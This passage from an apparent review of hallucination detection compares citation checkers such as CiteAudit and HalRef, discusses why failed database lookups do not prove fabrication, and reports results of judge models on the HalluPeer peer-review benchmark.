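| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 74.7 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2 | 14.2 | 75.2 | 14.3 |
| GPTZero (commercial tool) | 72.4 | 17.4 | 72.4 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 10.6 |

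CiteAudit is clearly ahead on the natural errors, but the comparison partly measures access to sources, because Shi and colleagues found that the proprietary models did not reliably search even when told to.

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the planted set but almost half of those in the natural set. Claude's false positive rate fell from 94% to 26% between the same two sets, so messier formatting in real manuscripts may not explain GPT-5.2's increase. For four other models, the number of false positives in the natural set is within one of the number expected from their rate on the planted set, though chance alone would typically shift it by about 20. Shi and colleagues take the similarity between the two sets of results as a sign that their planted errors are realistic. But agreement this close is hard to explain if the models judged two separate samples, so another group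 should repeat the test before anyone relies on the scores.

CiteAudit also counts a reference as fake if any field is inconsistent with the official record, with exceptions such as a different year for a preprint. Topaz and colleagues would class many of these as ordinary reference errors. According to CIDRAP, they cite earlier systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. Under CiteAudit's rule, most "fakes" in a medical journal could therefore be careless citations of real papers. This difference in definitions is concept shift within a single task, and an editor who wants to find only invented works needs a narrower rule.

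Even a false positive rate of 5.2% is high for this use. In a journal where 0.27% of references are invented and the rest are correct, only about one CiteAudit flag in 20 would point to an invented work. A paper with 40 correct references would get two false flags on average.

### Five open tools compared

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five openly available checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, unresolvable identifiers and works they could not verify.

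| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Problem references missed | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged 75% of genuine references and 73% of problematic ones, so on this sample its flags did not help identify the problematic ones. RefChecker missed only one problem, but at its false positive rate, a paper with 40 correct references would get about 20 false flags. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems come from one document, so the tools' ranking could easily change with other papers.

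Badalova and Mayr attribute the mistakes to faulty extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to formatting, limits on database access and gaps in coverage. A change of field should affect coverage most. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, which cover computer science well but omit most medical journals, so a genuine medical reference could fail all three lookups. Yet HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false flags of the five tools, so gaps in coverage cannot be the main cause of them in this test.

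### Why a failed lookup does not prove fabrication

A real work can look invented when its records are wrong, as with *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, a 2019 report by Alex Ray, Josh Achiam and Dario Amodei that OpenAI hosts on its own site. Sakai and colleagues found that the report's entries in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar omit Ray, the first author, and that one recorded link has expired. A wrong arXiv number for the report has also spread to hundreds of papers. An author who copies one of these entries will cite a real report with false details, and a checker that follows the arXiv number or the old link will not find it. Missing records cause similar errors in law, where some search agents treated genuine cases as invented.

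Finding a work in a search index does not prove that it exists. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. The paper does not exist, but other papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their method could count a nonexistent paper as real if it had been cited several times.

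Sakai and colleagues searched four databases for each cited title. They counted a match as failed if no record's title had a similarity of at least 0.9, calculated from the number of characters that would have to change to make the two titles identical. They found 2,950 papers with at least one failed match, which they then checked by hand.

| Failed matches in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invented reference | Share |
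|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 86% |

Sakai and colleagues suggest closer checks on papers with three or four failed matches. Flagging only papers with at least four would have given a precision of 77% but found only 59 of the 295 affected papers. Most affected papers contain just one or two invented references, so a threshold high enough to limit false accusations misses most of these papers.

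The error may also be in the database's copy of the reference. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the cited paper. In 229 of them, the reference was correct in the published PDF but wrong in the publisher's database. Another 188 were acceptable variants. Denny and colleagues therefore called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and the reference contained demonstrably false details. That standard is appropriate before accusing an author, but applying it takes far more work than an automatic lookup.

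### False statements in peer reviews

Checking a statement about a paper is a form of grounded detection. SciFact and Med-V1 test it with a short claim and an abstract. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests it on peer reviews of conference submissions, which are harder because they mix facts about the paper with opinions, and the evidence may be in a table or an appendix. *HalluPeer* counts a statement as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicts it or does not support it, and leaves opinions out.

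Lin and colleagues adapted their nine main types of error from earlier work on general text. They confirmed by hand that the examples below are genuine mistakes by reviewers.

| Type | What is wrong | Example from a real review |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A figure differs from the paper's | Asks why a threshold is 0.5 when the paper uses 0.2 |
| Entity | A name is wrong | Says the paper uses the model Phi-3 when it uses Phi-2 |
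| False concatenation | Facts about different things are mixed | Confuses strategies for two kinds of game, then complains of a contradiction |
| Attribution failure | A result or claim has the wrong source or none | Says a figure shows only one added object when it also shows other edits |
| Overgeneralization | The statement is broader than the evidence | Extends results on one kind of image generator to generative models in general |
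| Reasoning error | The conclusion does not follow | Says the method minimizes a quantity that it maximizes |
| Hyperbole | The statement exaggerates | Says most rival methods are less accurate when many are more accurate |
| Temporal | The time or degree of certainty is wrong | None among the 11 confirmed cases |
| Context-based meaning | A term is misread | Calls lower bounds "upper bounds" |

Some of these could affect a decision to accept the paper, while others, such as the wrong version of Phi, probably would not.

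To build the benchmark, Lin and colleagues collected 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and then planted errors.

1. A language model compares each review with the summary written by the senior reviewer, and keeps only reviews that clearly agree with it. This is meant to exclude reviews that already contain mistakes.
2. Another model labels each sentence by topic, such as novelty or evaluation.
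3. The system pairs the sentence with error types that suit it. A number error, for instance, needs a sentence with a number. The nine types divide into 205 more specific ones, each with its own instructions.
4. Qwen3-32B rewrites the sentence to include the error.
5. The same model checks that the meaning has changed, and discards the sentence if it has not.

The last step has the same gap as MedHallu's entailment check. A sentence's meaning can change while the sentence remains true of the paper, so some labels may be wrong.

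### Untrained and fine-tuned judges

Lin and colleagues tested general-purpose judges and versions of Qwen that they had fine-tuned on planted errors. Each judge decided whether a whole review contained an error and whether a single sentence did. The scores below are for NeurIPS 2024. The first row is a baseline based on the assumption, implied by the published scores, that half the reviews and a third of the sentences contain errors.

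| Judge | Accuracy, reviews | F1, reviews | Accuracy, sentences | F1, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

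HHEM, a small detector trained to check general text against sources, does no better than chance on whole reviews. GPT-5.2 does well on single sentences but flags most whole reviews, including about 73% of the clean ones. Training on the task makes even a 3-billion-parameter model more accurate than GPT-5.2, much as it did for Med-V1.

The fine-tuned judges may lead partly because they learned to recognize machine-rewritten text, since people wrote the clean sentences and a language model rewrote the faulty ones. Lin and colleagues tested for this by having Mistral and Llama plant the errors, and F1 hardly changed. This rules out reliance on Qwen's particular style, but the judges could still be detecting a style that language models share. Lin and colleagues also cut training inputs off at 4,096 tokens, much less than a full conference paper, so the judges may often have trained without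 seeing the passage that proved the error. A control set in which a model rephrased correct sentences without changing their meaning would show how much the judges rely on style.

### Twenty genuine errors in 1,161 reviews

Naturally occurring errors make a better test than planted ones. Two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the corresponding papers and found hallucinations in 20 reviews, a base rate of 1.7%. The fine-tuned judges had been trained only on ICLR reviews with planted errors.

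| Judge | Genuine errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141 clean reviews) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every review | 20 | 1,141 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% |

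Lin and colleagues emphasize that the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors. But with a false positive rate of 22.1% per review, it also raised 252 false alarms, so only 20 of its 272 flags were correct. Precision was similarly low on a larger set of NeurIPS reviews, where they inspected 200 of the judge's flags and confirmed 11 (5.5%).

Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on ICLR data helped much less with natural errors than with planted ones. It raised balanced accuracy from 83% to 89% on natural errors, and accuracy from 63% to 86% on planted errors in NeurIPS reviews. Before fine-tuning, the model was already much better at finding the natural errors, perhaps because the experts noticed mainly the conspicuous mistakes. If they overlooked subtler ones, some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct.

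Other false alarms occurred when reviewers repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper. These reviews were faithful to the paper, so they contained no hallucination under Lin and colleagues' definition. A judge that treats the paper as the standard of truth cannot establish that the paper is wrong. Doing so requires other sources or an expert in the subject.

Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose judge with no training on the task, caught 17 of the 20 errors the experts found and raised three false alarms. The fine-tuned judge caught all 20 but raised 252 false alarms. With so few errors, the difference in recall could be chance, but the difference in false alarms could not. Lin and colleagues propose using the fine-tuned judge as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. If that model were Claude, the screen would save computing costs, but Claude would still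 miss the same three errors. A conference that wanted to catch all 20 would have to read the 272 reviews flagged by the fine-tuned judge, instead of the 20 flagged by Claude.
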